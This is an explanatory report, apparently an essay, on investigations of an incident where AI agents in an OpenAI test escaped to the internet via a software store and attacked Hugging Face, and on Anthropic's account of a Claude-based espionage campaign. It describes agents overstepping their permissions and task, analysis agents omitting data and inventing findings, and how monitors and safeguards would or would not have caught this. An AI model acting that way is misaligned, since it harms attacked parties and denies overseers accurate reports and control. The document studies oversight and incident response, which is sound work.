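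Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Most of the evidence came from logs on the outside computer that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face matched these with its own platform's logs. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial language models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the material. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

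METR also used a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It traced messages to the agents that wrote them to determine which agents had assigned work to which others. It estimated from a random sample of 100 messages that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some of the records were unreliable, and METR could not rule out problems it had failed to notice.

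METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis because there were so many transcripts. Experts in the study by In and colleagues needed half an hour per run for much shorter traces, and even at that rate, 1,300 transcripts would take about 650 hours. OpenAI provided the roughly $400,000 of computing credit used for the analysis.

One of those agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its behaviour seem more reasonable than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Its account of who did what is therefore less certain than the timeline, which rests on logged times.

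METR examined only the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all of its transcripts date from July 7 or later. Its investigation did not cover the earlier training, the quality of OpenAI's response or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

### A fault above the agents

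*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation in which people chose the targets and set up instances of Anthropic's model Claude to carry out most of the espionage. The system split the attack into technical tasks for sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

A sub-agent in that campaign could follow its brief exactly and still contribute to the attack. Replacing it would not have helped, because the fault lay with the people who had set the goal and arranged for the work to be divided. Tracing the delegation chain leads to the culprits in this case, to an innocent employee in the supplier example, and to a company that had ordered a test but not the attack in the Hugging Face case.

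The two incidents also call for different kinds of monitoring. Because of the indistinguishability limit, detecting the espionage campaign requires monitoring the whole operation, such as all the tasks that one customer's agents carry out. At OpenAI, many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, so a monitor could have found strong evidence in a single transcript. But OpenAI had focused such monitoring on its internal coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

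Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days establishing its extent. Its account doesn't include the campaign's start date, so readers can't calculate the detection delay from it.

### Rates, and monitors that were not running

These reports show that such failures happen outside experiments and, in the Hugging Face case, how long detection took. They can't show how common the failures are. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, but the report gives the number of agents started only as "tens of thousands", so the share that took part could be 6% (of 20,000) or 1.3% (of 90,000). Even an exact figure would apply only to one unusual test with reduced safeguards and many impossible tasks.

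Observed delays are also a biased sample. They exclude failures that nobody has noticed, and may exclude failures that a company noticed and fixed without publishing them. The average delay in published cases could therefore be much shorter or longer than the average for all failures.

OpenAI says that its newer monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert would then have come by 04:38 on July 10 at the latest, up to 52 hours after the agents had reached the internet. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The number of agents would also have made an alert more likely. If a monitor caught only one participating agent in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would still have about a 70% chance of raising at least one alarm among 1,200 agents.

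But this claim is about a monitor that was not running at the time. OpenAI developed its current monitoring with knowledge of the incident and gives no false-positive rate for it. The events of June 27 also show that an alarm would not have been enough without the right response. OpenAI also ran another safeguard, which reviews risky tool calls before they happen, on some of the recorded runs and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is better evidence because the safeguard was tested on real actions, but OpenAI calls the result preliminary and does not report how many harmless actions the safeguard would have flagged.

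It is hard to judge how much the defenders' actions shortened the attack. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. The number of recovered actions fell by half from July 11 to July 12, before Hugging Face cut off access, so a reader who saw only the daily totals might have credited a monitor with the drop.

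None of the accounts reports a static risk score for the agents. A score based only on declared permissions would probably have been misleading. The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through the software store, which they were allowed to use and which could reach the internet. To reflect that risk, the score would have had to treat everything the store could reach as reachable by each agent.
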